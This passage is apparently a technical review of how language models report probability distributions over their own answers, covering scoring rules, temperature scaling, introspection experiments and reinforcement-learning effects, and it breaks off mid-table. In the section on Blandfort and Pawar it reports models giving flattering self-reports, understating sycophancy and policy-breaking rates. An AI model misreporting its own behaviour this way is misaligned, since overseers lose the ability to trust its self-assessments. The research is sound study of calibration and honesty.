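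In the last approach, Kirchhof and colleagues drew 10 or 20 real answers from a model, put them in a prompt and asked the same model to summarise them. The target was again the model's own answers. The sample limits how accurate such a report can be, and with 20 draws the standard error on a probability of 0.5 is 0.11.

### What asking for a whole distribution changes

Wang, Ma and Liu ran their comparison on several models and five sets of questions. The table gives GPT-4.1's Brier penalties, where lower is better.

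| Questions | Single confidence | Two likeliest answers | Full distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA (medical exams) | 0.059 | 0.052 | 0.056 |
| MMLU-Pro (many subjects) | 0.172 | 0.141 | 0.124 |
| MedXpertQA (hard medical) | 0.559 | 0.399 | 0.309 |
| HotpotQA (open, multi-step) | 0.291 | 0.232 | 0.208 |
| MedCaseReasoning (open, diagnosis) | 0.284 | 0.248 | 0.211 |

Asking for the full distribution worked best on every question set except the easiest. It also led the models to write longer reasoning, but a longer prompt with more detailed guidance did not produce the same gain, so the benefit seems to come from having to divide the probability among rival answers. Scores on hard questions were still poor. GPT-4.1 was right on about 40% of MedXpertQA, and giving a probability of 40% every time would have scored 0.24, better than any of the three formats.

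Mathematics was an exception. On olympiad problems, asking a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model for a distribution over possible answers lowered its accuracy from 73% to 67% and raised its Brier penalty from 0.240 to 0.298. Wang, Ma and Liu attribute this to step-by-step derivations leaving few plausible alternatives to list. Reinforcement learning recovered most of the loss.

These penalties compare only the probability of the chosen answer with whether that answer was right. A model could divide the remaining probability among the other answers at random and get the same score. The study therefore shows that stating a distribution improves the probability given for the chosen answer, but not whether the other probabilities are accurate, which matters just as much for a self-report.

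### Making the numbers add up

Stated probabilities do not always sum to one. In the 2024 tests by Wang, Szarvas and colleagues, the probabilities from two Claude models summed to one more than 95% of the time on tasks with 2 or 6 labels, and less often with 60 labels. Those from Mixtral, an open-weight model, did so 75%, 74% and 58% of the time on the three tasks. Researchers usually correct the total by dividing each number by it, which assumes that the model inflated every number in the same proportion. If the model instead counted one answer twice under two names, the division spreads that error over all the other answers. Wang, Ma and Liu were stricter during reinforcement learning, giving any badly formatted reply a reward of −1, the same as for a wrong answer stated with complete confidence.

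The standard correction for a model that is generally too confident is temperature scaling. A neural network produces a raw score zᵢ, called a logit, for each label. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by dividing each exp(zᵢ) by the sum of the exponentials over all labels. Temperature scaling divides every logit by a constant τ before the softmax, and the evaluator chooses the τ that works best on a validation set. As with sampling temperature, a τ above 1 flattens the distribution and a τ below 1 sharpens it.

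Closed models expose no logits, so one shortcut is to use the stated probabilities instead. This applies softmax to numbers that are already probabilities, which Wang, Szarvas and colleagues call re-softmaxing. The inputs lie between 0 and 1, so their exponentials lie between 1 and e. With K labels and τ = 1, every output must fall between 1/(K − 1 + e) and e/(K − 1 + e). A stated 100% becomes 73% with two labels and 4.4% with 60. The running example, (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), becomes (0.39, 0.32, 0.29).

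Fitting τ masks the flattening caused by re-softmaxing but doesn't reverse it. On film reviews, the stated probabilities were overconfident, which calls for a τ above 1, but the best value after re-softmaxing was 0.31 because τ also had to compensate for the flattening. The fitted τ therefore no longer shows whether the original probabilities were overconfident or underconfident.

The repair is to recover stand-ins for the logits by taking logarithms, and then to scale those:

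corrected pᵢ = pᵢ^(1/τ) / Σ pⱼ^(1/τ).

At τ = 1, the correction only divides by the total, so it also corrects reports whose probabilities do not sum to one. With 60 labels, the correction cut the average gap between Claude 2's confidence and its accuracy from 14.5 to 7.2 percentage points, at τ = 1.53. A stated zero stays zero at every τ, so the correction cannot restore an answer whose probability the model rounded to zero.

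The same formula can correct self-reports if the evaluator chooses τ by comparing the reports with sampled answers instead of correct labels. At τ = 1.5, the exaggerated report (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) becomes roughly (0.52, 0.33, 0.16), and its quadratic loss against (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) falls from 0.02 to 0.003. The formula never changes the order of the answers, so a report that puts the wrong answer first still does so after the correction.

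Without further instruction, most of the stated probabilities were rounded to multiples of 0.1. When Wang, Szarvas and colleagues asked Claude 3 for two decimals on film reviews, the largest gap between confidence and accuracy in any confidence band fell from 52.5 to 10.2 points, while the average gap rose slightly, from 1.0 to 1.8. Requesting two decimals is still worthwhile because it separates cases that would otherwise receive the same probability.

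### Telling the model how its report will be scored

A prompt can also state the scoring rule. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* on four medical diagnosis tasks, with 200 cases per task and five repetitions. In one prompt, they asked for the probability that the patient had the condition. In another, they also stated that the reply would be scored by mean squared error, a proper score. The target was the true diagnosis.

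GPT-5's and DeepSeek R1's reports differed between the two prompts about as much as they did when the same prompt was repeated. Llama 4 Scout's reports changed substantially more. The comparison measures only the size of the change, so Llama's reports could have become more or less accurate.

Yamin and colleagues also asked each model separately whether it would diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer. In all 16 combinations of model and task, the decision carried information about the true diagnosis that the stated probability lacked. The reports therefore had room to improve, which complicates the reading that the stronger models were already reporting as honestly as they could. Naming a proper score was not enough to make GPT-5 or DeepSeek change their reports much. This is unsurprising, since a model gets no reward from a scoring rule described in a prompt. Propriety could matter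 for self-reports when the rule is used in training, because the model is then rewarded according to it.

### Predicting oneself against being predicted by another model

The best evidence that models can predict their own answers comes from Binder and colleagues. They recorded a model's answers to prompts such as unfinished Wikipedia sentences and number sequences, and extracted a property from each answer, like its second character or whether it was even. They then fine-tuned the model on 30,000 examples of predicting these properties without written reasoning, and tested it on six datasets not used in training.

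Before this training, models did about as well as they would have by always guessing the most common value of the property. Training raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 32.6% to 49.4%. The gain alone shows little, since the training examples might have taught the model general facts about its own habits. Binder and colleagues therefore trained a second model on the same number and mix of examples of the first model's behaviour.

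| Model being predicted | Accuracy predicting itself | Accuracy of the other model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 3.1 70B) |

Each model predicted itself better than the other model predicted it, so a difference in general ability cannot explain the result. Extra data did not close the gap, as GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off at 35.2%. The advantage was not universal, and for the older GPT-3.5 it was only 0.8 percentage points.

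Binder and colleagues also found that the spread of a model's sampled predictions about itself roughly matched the spread of its answers, although the training covered only the likeliest answer. They cited this result in the 2024 forum exchange. For the test, they took 1,000 new prompts and sampled predictions and answers 20 times each at temperature 1. If a model names "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%, it should predict "a" as the second character on 70% of runs. On a task of continuing a list of animals, Llama's predictions deviated from this ideal by an average of 23.0 percentage points before training and 8.7 after. A different model trained to predict Llama still deviated by 21.3 points. The self-predictions also tracked the second and third likeliest characters.

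This is the closest any of these experiments comes to an accurate self-report over several answers, but the improvement was weaker for Llama on other properties. GPT-4o's results were more consistent. The measure also comes from a calibration curve, which averages over many prompts, so a prediction that is too high on one prompt can offset one that is too low on another. A typical report may therefore have been further from the truth than the average deviation of 8.7 points.

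After training GPT-4o to predict its own behaviour, Binder and colleagues also changed that behaviour by fine-tuning the model on 1,000 answers written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This fine-tuning included no self-prediction questions. On new prompts where the model's answers had changed, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7%. If the model had been relying on a memory of its earlier behaviour, its predictions should have matched the old behaviour more often.

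However, the models could not reliably predict the third word of their reply or the name of the main character in a story they would write. The training also did not consistently help on other tests of self-knowledge, such as whether copies of a model could coordinate.

### Describing the distribution in words

Kirchhof and colleagues tested models that had to describe the whole range of their answers in one reply. The results were much worse than in Binder's study, where the models never stated a probability.

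The SelfReflect metric hides a word in a new answer from the model and has a second model predict it, once with the summary as context and once with 50 sampled answers. If the summary contains the same information as the samples, the two sets of word probabilities should match. The score is the average distance between them, so lower is better. The table gives scores, multiplied by 1,000, for 3,000 factual questions. The first column is a baseline in which the model answers the question, taking the most probable token at each step.

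| Model | Plain answer | Asked for all possibilities | Reasons about possibilities first | Summarises 20 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 72B | 91 | 94 | 96 | 84 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 94 | 98 | 104 | 88 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 100 | 113 | 120 | 96 |
| QwQ 32B (reasoning model) | 96 | 105 | – | 90 |
| Qwen3 32B (reasoning model) | 93 | 96 | – | 85 |

Asking the tested models to describe their possible answers gave a less faithful picture of those answers than letting them answer normally. Most of the 16 conventional models did worse with written reasoning, and all four reasoning models did worse when describing the range of possible answers than when simply answering.

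The plain answer is a stronger baseline than it looks, because Qwen2.5 72B gave the same answer every time on half of the questions, and for those the plain answer is the ideal summary. On 36% of questions, the model's reasoned summary mentioned several possibilities even though its sampled answers agreed. The plain answer made the opposite error on 46%, naming one option when the samples contained several. The model could list plausible alternatives, but these were often answers someone might give rather than answers the model itself would give.

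The problem mostly disappeared when the prompt included sampled answers. Ten samples were nearly as good as twenty, and on a smaller set of questions Qwen's summaries scored 88, compared with 90 for human summaries of the same kind of samples. The models' main difficulty was therefore in finding out what their answers were, not in describing them.

SelfReflect is imprecise when judging exact probabilities. On multiple-choice questions, where Kirchhof and colleagues could compute the true distance between stated and actual percentages, its ranking of summaries for a single question had a correlation of 0.66 with the true ranking, compared with 0.80 for a language model acting as judge. Averaged over 1,000 questions, both ranked the types of summary perfectly. SelfReflect scores are therefore good evidence for comparing methods, but they are only weak evidence of how accurate any one report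 is.

### Predicting a choice that comes after reasoning

*Me, Myself, and π* reports a more favourable result on a harder target. One task in its benchmark, Introspect-Bench, presents an ethical dilemma with two possible actions, selected because three judge models disagreed about it. The target is the average of the model's choice probabilities over ten runs with written reasoning. The model then predicts, without reasoning, what it would choose after reasoning, again over ten runs. For comparison, it also answers the dilemma directly without reasoning, which the paper calls its "gut" response.

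GPT-5.2's self-prediction was much closer to the reasoned distribution than its gut response was, as measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, at a range of reasoning efforts. The paper concludes that models have access to their long-term behaviour before they carry it out.

The baseline is too easy to support that conclusion. Suppose the model chooses one action with probability 0.7 in the reasoned runs, and its gut response gives that action probability 0.99. The divergence is 0.78 nats, whereas a constant 50–50 report, which requires no self-knowledge, would get 0.08. Because the logarithmic penalty on extreme answers is so large, any prompt that makes the model hedge will look like self-knowledge. A fairer comparison would include both a constant 50–50 report and the gut response softened by a fitted temperature.

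The paper's analysis of a smaller model, Qwen3-32B, is compatible with this explanation. With the self-prediction prompt, the model's attention spread more evenly over the text of the dilemma, and transferring that attention pattern to the direct run reproduced about 24% of the shift in its choice. The paper conjectures that spreading attention leads to a broader analysis of the dilemma. If so, the prompt may have improved the model's answer without giving it any information about itself.

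Introspect-Bench also found that, without fine-tuning, models were on average better at predicting themselves than other models were at predicting them (p = 0.021). This is better evidence of self-knowledge than the divergence result, but the average combines the dilemmas with quite different tasks, such as guessing a secret word from clues.

### The same question about AI in general

Blandfort and Pawar tested how much of a model's self-description is about that model. They used nine behavioural tests, including tests of demographic bias, lying under pressure and breaking policy as an agent, and divided each into conditions. In the sycophancy test, for example, each condition is an exam subject, and the measured rate is how often the model abandons a correct answer when the user pushes back. The model predicts its rate for each condition, and the main score is the correlation between predicted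 and measured rates. This correlation measures whether the model can tell which conditions have higher rates, even if its predictions are too high or too low overall.

| Basis of the prediction | Mean correlation |
|---|---|
| Model asked about itself, given a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| Same question about capable AI agents in general | 0.16 |
| Model asked about itself, shown the exact test items | 0.24 |
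| Same question about capable AI agents in general | 0.28 |
| Average of other models' predictions about themselves, same items | 0.35 |
| Average measured behaviour of the other models | 0.53 |

Direct self-reports were almost useless. Llama 3.3 70B predicted that it would give in to pushback 0% of the time in every subject, so its predictions couldn't be used to rank the subjects. Showing models the actual questions improved their predictions, but it helped just as much when they were asked about AI agents in general instead of themselves. A model shown its own record on other conditions predicted its behavior with a correlation of 0.19, while a different model shown the same record reached 0.28.

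The figure of 0.35 for other models slightly overstates their accuracy, because averaging several predictions removes noise that a single model's prediction keeps. In a comparison without this problem, Blandfort and Pawar scored each model's predictions against every model's behaviour. The predictions had a correlation of 0.27 with the behaviour of the model that made them and 0.25 with that of the other models. This advantage of 0.02 is very small compared with the gaps of 13 to 17 points in Binder's experiments.

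A small advantage would be uninformative if the models all behaved alike. On the capability test they nearly did, with only about 4% of the reliably measurable variation specific to each model. On the tests of agents breaking policy, that share was as high as 97%, so there were large differences between models for self-reports to capture. In the two such tests built on τ²-bench, a benchmark for conversational agents, questions about the model itself scored higher than questions about agents in general (0.11 versus −0.09, and 0.22 versus 0.02). But the average of other models' self-predictions scored 0.24 and 0.21, so even there the first-person answers contained little information that other models' answers lacked.

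Asking a model about itself, rather than about agents in general, consistently made the estimates more flattering. On the six tests where a high rate is harmful, self-reports were 15 percentage points lower when the model was given a description of the test, and 9 points lower when it saw the items. On the capability test, where a high rate reflects well on the model, self-reports were higher. This bias matters for any self-report where one of the possible answers is embarrassing. A model that leaks a password in one reply out of a thousand has a reason from its training to say "never", even if it can estimate such a small rate accurately.

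Larger models' self-reports were not clearly more accurate. The frontier group, which included GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, did better than the smaller models by 0.02 (95% interval −0.12 to 0.17), so the result doesn't rule out a modest improvement.

### The dispute over privileged access

Binder and colleagues present their result as evidence of privileged access, meaning that a model can learn facts about itself that an outsider with the same training data cannot. The argument depends on the outsider being a fair comparison. They concede that one model's failure to predict another is evidence, but not proof, that the fact could not be derived from the data. Blandfort and Pawar argue that the measured behaviour of other models is a stronger control than an outside model trained on a finite set of examples. In their tests, this control predicted better than every form of self-prediction.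 But they tested a different kind of behaviour, so their findings do not overturn Binder's result for the behaviour it covers.

In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) also require introspection to be more reliable than any process a third party could use with equal or less computation. Summarising one's own sampled answers fails this test, because anyone can draw the same samples. Read strictly, the condition may also rule out Binder's one-word predictions, since asking the model a question directly takes no more computation than asking it to predict its answer. Song and colleagues nevertheless cite Binder's work as evidence of privileged access. An accurate stated distribution would pass more easily because it would replace 50 or more runs with one, which is the main practical reason to want self-reports.

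In their experiment, four models each wrote a sentence and then classified their own sampling temperature as high or low. They nearly always answered "high" after a request for a "crazy" sentence and answered "low" after a request for a factual one, whatever the real setting. They were no more accurate than chance, or than other models given the same sentence. Because a model's answer distribution depends on temperature, a model that cannot detect its temperature cannot determine which distribution to report unless the prompt states the setting.

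In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) define a strong sense of introspection that requires both privileged access and the ability of a model to represent its own representations as such, as some computer programs can inspect descriptions of their own variables. They accept that Binder's result meets the first requirement but say it is consistent with simulation, in which the model runs the computation it would normally run for the object question, then reads off the property. Binder and colleagues suggest the same mechanism, so the disagreement is largely about what counts as introspection.

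Earlier work asked models to predict labels computed from their own internal activations and treated success as a sign of introspection. Singh and colleagues found that simple classifiers that saw only the input did as well as the models. When the researchers removed the link between the labels and the meaning of the text, the models' accuracy fell almost to that of always choosing the more common label. So a label computed from a model's internals can still be predictable from the input alone. The same applies to answer distributions. If any competent reader could guess that a model will answer "Paris" nearly every time, a correct self-report on that question is no evidence of self-knowledge.

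None of these requirements determines whether a self-report is accurate. A report based on simulation or on general knowledge of how AI models behave can still match the sampled answers. The dispute matters when nobody can check the report, because general knowledge will give wrong answers where a model is unusual. A report based on the model's own computation should remain accurate in those cases, as the reports from Binder's models partly did after the models' behaviour changed.

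### Predicting one answer and predicting a rate

The positive and negative results may both be right, because they concern different quantities. When Binder and colleagues ask a model for the second character of the reply it would give to a question, the prompt includes that question. The model can therefore form its answer while processing the prompt. It then needs only an extra step to derive the requested property from that answer, and fine-tuning can teach that step.

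A rate across situations is not available to the model in the same way. The question "How often do you abandon a correct answer in physics?" refers to many conversations, none of which is in the prompt. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that no single pass through the network represents such a rate. It would appear only if someone ran all the conversations. To state it, the model would need either a stored fact about itself, which there is no reason to expect from ordinary training, or a way of simulating many cases at once. Showing the model the exact items removes part of the difficulty, but it still has to combine its likely behaviour on all of them. In Blandfort and Pawar's fine-tuning experiments, learning to predict single replies did not help models predict rates.

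Sampling also worked better on the actual question than on similar ones. In Kirchhof and colleagues' study, models' self-reports improved when the models first sampled answers to the question at hand. Blandfort and Pawar also used a model's behaviour on newly written scenarios to predict its behaviour on similar real ones, but the correlation was only 0.14. Repeated answers to the actual question are samples from the distribution being predicted, whereas answers to similar questions may be distributed differently.

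A self-report about one object question falls between the two, depending on the answer's length. If the answer is a single token, the network computes the probabilities of A, B and C together, so a single pass contains the whole distribution. This would explain how Binder's models could match the spread of their answers after training on only the most likely one. If the model writes out its reasoning first, the distribution is an average over many possible texts, and no single pass contains it. That is much closer to a rate across situations, even though there is only one question. On this account, self-reports should be most accurate for short answers without reasoning, and should get less accurate as more of the answer depends on text the model has not yet written. The failures of Binder's models with story characters fit this pattern. The dilemmas in Introspect-Bench would be evidence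 against this account if GPT-5.2's self-predictions also beat a hedged gut response.

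## Training reports with a scoring rule when the target stays fixed

A scoring rule affects a model only when a developer uses it in training. In the simplest setup, the developer freezes one copy of the model, samples and stores its answers to many object questions, and trains a second copy to predict those answers. The stored answers are a *fixed target* because training the second copy doesn't change them.

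When the target stays fixed, a strictly proper rule makes accurate reporting the best policy if two other conditions hold. The reward must depend only on the report and the recorded answer. This excludes methods such as *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), which trains a model on its answer and its confidence in that answer together. Training must also reach the policy with the highest expected reward.

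### The best report string

A scoring rule scores a distribution, but a language model samples text. It might write "A 50%, B 30%, C 20%" on one run and "A 60%, B 30%, C 10%" on the next. In reinforcement learning, the model writes a report, a program reads off the numbers and scores them against a recorded answer, and an update makes high-scoring text more likely. Let π(s) be the probability that the model writes report string s, and let p_s be the distribution that s states. If the frozen copy's answer distribution is q, the expected reward is

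Σ π(s)·S(p_s, q).

This is a weighted average of fixed numbers, one for each string, so the best policy is to always write the highest-scoring string, just as the accuracy-seeking guesser always gave the most probable answer. Since S(p_s, q) = G(q) − d(p_s, q), that string's stated distribution has the smallest divergence from q. If several wordings state the same distribution, the model can mix them without lowering its average score. A single report can still express uncertainty, unlike the guesser's single answer.

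In *Judging with Confidence*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) prove a version of this for two outcomes. They train models to state the probability that a person would prefer response B to response A. Under a Brier reward, the best policy always writes a readable report and always states the true preference rate. Any randomness in the stated number lowers the expected reward.

If the model cannot tell two questions apart, it has to give both the same report. The best report is the average of their answer distributions, because the expected score is linear in the answer distribution q.

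### Reports in steps of 5% or 10%

Models tend to state round numbers, so they may not be able to report the exact distribution. The running example, (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), can be written in steps of 5% or 10%, but (0.78, 0.20, 0.02) cannot. For that distribution, the rounded report with the best expected score differs between the two main scoring rules.

| Step size | Best report, quadratic rule | Best report, logarithmic rule |
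|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80, 20, 0 | 70, 20, 10 |
| 5% | 80, 20, 0 | 75, 20, 5 |
| 1% | 78, 20, 2 | 78, 20, 2 |

Under the quadratic rule, the best report is the grid point nearest to q in Euclidean distance. Rounding every probability down to a whole step, then giving the leftover steps to the answers that lost most in the rounding, produces this point. Under the logarithmic rule, every answer that can occur first gets one step, to avoid an infinite penalty. Each further step then goes to the answer where it adds most to Σ q(j) ln p(j).

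When a model must report probabilities for two answers in 10% steps, an answer with a true probability of 4% gets the best expected score from a report of 0% under the quadratic rule and 10% under the logarithmic rule. The rules nearly agree at less extreme probabilities. For example, the best report changes from 10% to 20% at a true probability of 15% under the quadratic rule and 14.5% under the logarithmic rule. If more than ten answers can occur, every report in 10% steps must give at least one of them 0%, so every report has an expected logarithmic score of minus infinity and training can't favor one over another.

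### How close training can get

Near the optimum, the incentive to report more accurately is very weak. In the running example, the expected quadratic score of the report (0.51, 0.29, 0.20) is only 0.0002 worse than the accurate report's. The difference between the two scores on a single recorded answer has a standard deviation of about 0.017, so it takes roughly 30,000 answers to tell the reports apart reliably. No developer will collect that many answers to one question, so a model can learn fine distinctions only by pooling evidence across many questions.

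Pooling also protects against memorisation. If a developer records one answer per question and reuses the same data for many rounds, a model that memorises the pairs scores best by stating 100% for the recorded answer. A strictly proper scoring rule doesn't prevent this, because the recorded answer occurs every time in that training set. The developer can avoid the problem by drawing new answers from the frozen copy in each round, and can detect it by testing on unseen questions.

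### Supervised training copies the noise

A developer could instead write out the observed frequencies as text and use supervised fine-tuning to train the model to reproduce them. The usual loss is cross-entropy, the average of −ln π(s) over the target strings. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that cross-entropy is a strictly proper scoring rule. But cross-entropy scores the model's distribution over the strings it writes, which is different from the distribution those strings state.

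With one recorded answer per question, the target text in the running example is "A 100%" half the time, "B 100%" 30% of the time and "C 100%" 20% of the time. A model that minimises cross-entropy learns to write those three reports in those proportions. Their average, (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), is exactly right, but each report is badly wrong, and the average quadratic loss per report is 0.62. Reinforcement learning on the same recorded answers would instead favour "A 50%, B 30%, C 20%" on every run.

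Recording n answers per question divides the loss from copied noise by n. At n = 10 this loss is 0.062, still three times that of the exaggerated report (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), and the model would write the exact distribution in only about one run in twelve. Choosing the most probable token at each step helps at n = 10, where it gives "A 50%, B 30%, C 20%", but at n = 1 it gives "A 100%" every time. Averaging sampled reports also works but takes many runs. For models that predict one answer per run, like those of Binder and colleagues, copying the spread is the goal.

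Li, Li and colleagues compared the two kinds of training on a target much like a frozen copy. Gemini 2.5 Flash, playing randomly chosen personas, voted on which of two responses, A or B, was better, and smaller models learned to state the share of votes for B. Both kinds of training used 50,000 votes. The table gives the mean squared error on held-out questions, measured against the share among ten votes.

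| Training | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.126 | 0.182 |
| Supervised, 5,000 questions with 10 votes each | 0.097 | 0.114 |
| Reinforcement, Brier reward, 50,000 questions with 1 vote each | 0.076 | 0.089 |
| Reinforcement, logarithmic reward, same votes | 0.093 | 0.119 |
| Temperature scaling of the untrained model's token probabilities | 0.084 | 0.117 |

The Brier reward did best on both models. Li, Li and colleagues attribute this to its tenfold larger set of questions, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the training loss. With ten votes per question, copied noise adds at most 0.025 to the error and could explain part of the gap. A cleaner test would use supervised training on the same 50,000 single votes, which should produce reports of 0% and 100% by the argument above. The logarithmic reward may have done worse because of its heavy penalties, which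 Li, Li and colleagues think make training unstable. On Gemma, it did worse than temperature scaling, which needs no fine-tuning.

### ConfTuner's loss over confidence tokens

Reinforcement learning samples a report and scores it, which adds noise. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, avoid that noise for a single number. Their model answers a question and then writes "Confidence:" followed by a number from 0 to N, with N = 100 for percentages. At that position the network computes a probability for every possible number, so the loss can take all of them into account at once. If w(t) is the probability of writing number t, and y is 1 when the answer is correct and 0 otherwise, the *tokenized Brier score* is

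Σ w(t)·(y − t/N)².

They prove that the expected loss is smallest when the model puts all its probability on the number closest to its true chance of being correct. If that chance is 0.667, the best policy is to write 67 every time. The proof repeats the argument about report strings. The loss is linear in w, so putting all the probability on one number minimizes it, and the best number is the grid point nearest the minimum of a parabola. The loss also equals the squared error of the average stated number plus the variance of the stated numbers, so a model whose numbers are right only on average is still penalized for their variance.

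Li, Wu and colleagues trained three models on 2,000 HotpotQA questions, with one response per question. The table shows the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy, in percentage points. The last two columns show averages across HotpotQA and four question sets the models had not trained on.

| Model | HotpotQA, before | HotpotQA, after | Five sets, before | Five sets, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
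| Llama 3.1 8B | 48.0 | 4.1 | 27.7 | 10.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 63.1 | 42.1 | 37.8 | 28.7 |
| Ministral 8B | 67.7 | 10.3 | 43.9 | 18.8 |

The guarantee holds only if training reaches the optimum. Qwen's loss has the same guarantee as Llama's, but after training its confidence was still 42 points away from its accuracy on the dataset it had trained on.

A small gap alone is also weak evidence, because Llama answered about a third of HotpotQA questions correctly and could have closed the gap by always stating 33%. Averaged over the five sets, the chance that a correct answer received higher confidence than a wrong one rose from 59% to 67%, which is better evidence.

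In these results, the model stated its confidence that its answer was correct after giving the answer. When the trained Llama had to state its confidence first, the average gap grew from 10.8 to 17.7 points. A self-report always comes before the answer it predicts, so the model would also lack the help of having already answered.

### Extending the loss to several answers

Using the same loss for a whole distribution would require the probability of every possible report. There are 5,151 possible reports for three answers in whole percentages, and about 4.6 million for five. Each report also spans several tokens, so the network doesn't compute all their probabilities in one pass.

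The quadratic rule offers a way round this because its penalty is a sum over answers. The developer can apply the tokenized score to each number separately:

Σⱼ Σₜ wⱼ(t)·(t/100 − 1{i = j})²,

where wⱼ(t) is the probability of writing t for answer j, and i is the recorded answer. The best number for each answer is then the whole percentage nearest to q(j), whatever numbers come before it. The prompt has to fix the list of answers, and each number has to be a single token. During training, the earlier numbers should be ones the model itself would write, so that it learns from the text it will meet in use.

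The stated numbers may not sum to exactly 100, as when three equally likely answers each get 33. This isn't a problem under the quadratic rule, because the accurate report is still best even if nothing forces the numbers to sum to 100. The logarithmic rule needs that constraint because it is local, meaning that it scores only the probability stated for the outcome that occurs. Without the constraint, the model would do best by stating 100% for every answer.

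### The pull of the starting model

Developers often subtract a penalty for departing from the model as it was before training, to keep its text fluent and stop it from exploiting flaws in the reward. The penalty is usually λ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the new policy from the starting policy π₀. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) proves that the penalised objective has a unique optimum, which multiplies the starting probabilities by the exponential of the reward. For reports, G(q) is the same for every string and cancels, leaving

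π(s) ∝ π₀(s)·exp(−d(p_s, q)/λ).

The reward is now improper in effect, because the reports that do best depend on the starting model's tendencies as well as on q. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) describes how a very strong penalty leaves the starting model unchanged, and how only the reward matters as the penalty approaches zero.

With the penalty, training can leave small errors common while nearly eliminating large ones. Suppose that q is (0.78, 0.20, 0.02) and that the starting model writes "80, 20, 0" a hundred times as often as "78, 20, 2". The quadratic loss from rounding is 0.0008. With λ = 0.001, training improves the odds of the exact report over the rounded one only by a factor of e^0.8, or 2.2, so the rounded report remains about 45 times as common. For the two reports to be equally common, λ would have to be about 0.00017. If q is instead (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), a habitual "80,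 15, 5" has a loss of 0.135, and training with λ = 0.001 cuts its odds against the exact report by a factor of e^135.

A penalised model may therefore lose its worst overconfidence while still preferring round numbers. Under the logarithmic rule, the stated zero would disappear too.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) adds that a string that starts with zero probability can never gain any. Language models rarely assign exactly zero, but a report too rare to appear during training gets no reward and has the same problem. Ye and colleagues set the penalty to zero when they trained their forecaster. *SAGE* (2026), which trains expressions of uncertainty towards a target computed from repeated answers, deliberately keeps an effect similar to the penalty's. It weights each sampled expression by exp(r/T), where r is its reward, so an inferior expression keeps some weight at any T above zero.

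ConfTuner's experiments show both benefits and drawbacks of regularisation. Li, Wu and colleagues added the ordinary supervised loss to keep each model close to its original behaviour, and measured the confidence gap on HotpotQA.

| Model | Without the extra term | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.2 | 4.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 42.1 | 43.6 |
| Ministral 8B | 10.3 | 18.0 |

Li, Wu and colleagues attribute Llama's gain to better formatting, since without the extra term the model sometimes omitted its confidence or repeated text. Ministral didn't have these problems, and the extra term mostly made its results worse.

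Some regularisers act directly on the stated confidence. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) adds a bonus of 4c(1 − c) for a stated confidence c, to stop the confidence from collapsing to 0 or 1. Added to a Brier reward with weight w, the bonus moves the best report from the true probability η towards 0.5, to (η + 2w)/(1 + 4w). At w = 0.1, a model that is right 90% of the time maximises its expected reward by stating 79%.

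### Dividing rewards by their standard deviation

The training algorithm itself can cause reported probabilities to collapse to 0 or 1. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a popular method for training reasoning models, samples a group of G reports on the same question and scores them all against the same recorded answer. Each report's *advantage* is its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the group's standard deviation plus a small constant ε. Training then makes reports with positive advantages more likely.

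Subtracting the mean does no harm. Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, show that it only scales the expected advantage by a factor of (G − 1)/G. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) likewise identifies the division as the only step that changes the objective.

With two reports, the division keeps only the sign of the difference between their rewards, as *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out. Suppose the frozen copy answers "yes" 70% of the time, and the two reports put "yes" at 70% and 90%. Under the logarithmic rule, the 90% report scores 0.25 higher when the answer is "yes" and 1.10 lower when it is "no", so its average score is 0.15 lower. After the division, the gap between the two rewards is the same size whichever answer comes up. The 90% report scores higher seven times out of ten, so training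 favours it despite its lower average score. Training favours the higher of any two reports in the same way, so the stated probability keeps rising towards 100%.

For larger groups, Bereket and Leskovec derive an approximation. Write r(x, 1) and r(x, 0) for the rewards of report x when the answer is "yes" and "no", μ₁ and μ₀ for their averages over the model's reports, and σ₁ and σ₀ for their standard deviations. If the true probability of "yes" is p, the expected advantage of x is roughly

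p·(r(x, 1) − μ₁)/(σ₁ + ε) + (1 − p)·(r(x, 0) − μ₀)/(σ₀ + ε).

This would be the true advantage without the two denominators, which make the model train as if "yes" had a probability proportional to p/(σ₁ + ε) instead of p. When the reports cluster above 50%, rewards vary more after a "no" than after a "yes", so σ₀ exceeds σ₁ and the division shrinks the penalty for overconfidence.

The slopes of the scoring rule determine the size of the effect. For reports clustered tightly around x, σ₁/σ₀ is (1 − x)/x under any smooth strictly proper rule. If ε is negligible, training therefore pushes the model towards the true odds multiplied by x/(1 − x). A model that correctly reports 70% moves towards 84%, and once there, towards 93%. This calculation supports Bereket and Leskovec's conjecture that other strictly proper rules would also cause overconfidence.

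Two experiments tested the prediction with a logarithmic reward. The first was a simulation in which 10,000 questions fell into 20 categories, each with its own rate of "yes" answers, and a minimal model chose a probability between 1% and 99%. In the second, Qwen3-4B predicted whether reducing a particular gene's activity would strongly affect a cell, with laboratory results as the outcomes. The calibration gaps below are in percentage points.

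| Algorithm | Simulation | Gene experiments | Accuracy, gene experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 23.9 | 29.2 | 67% |
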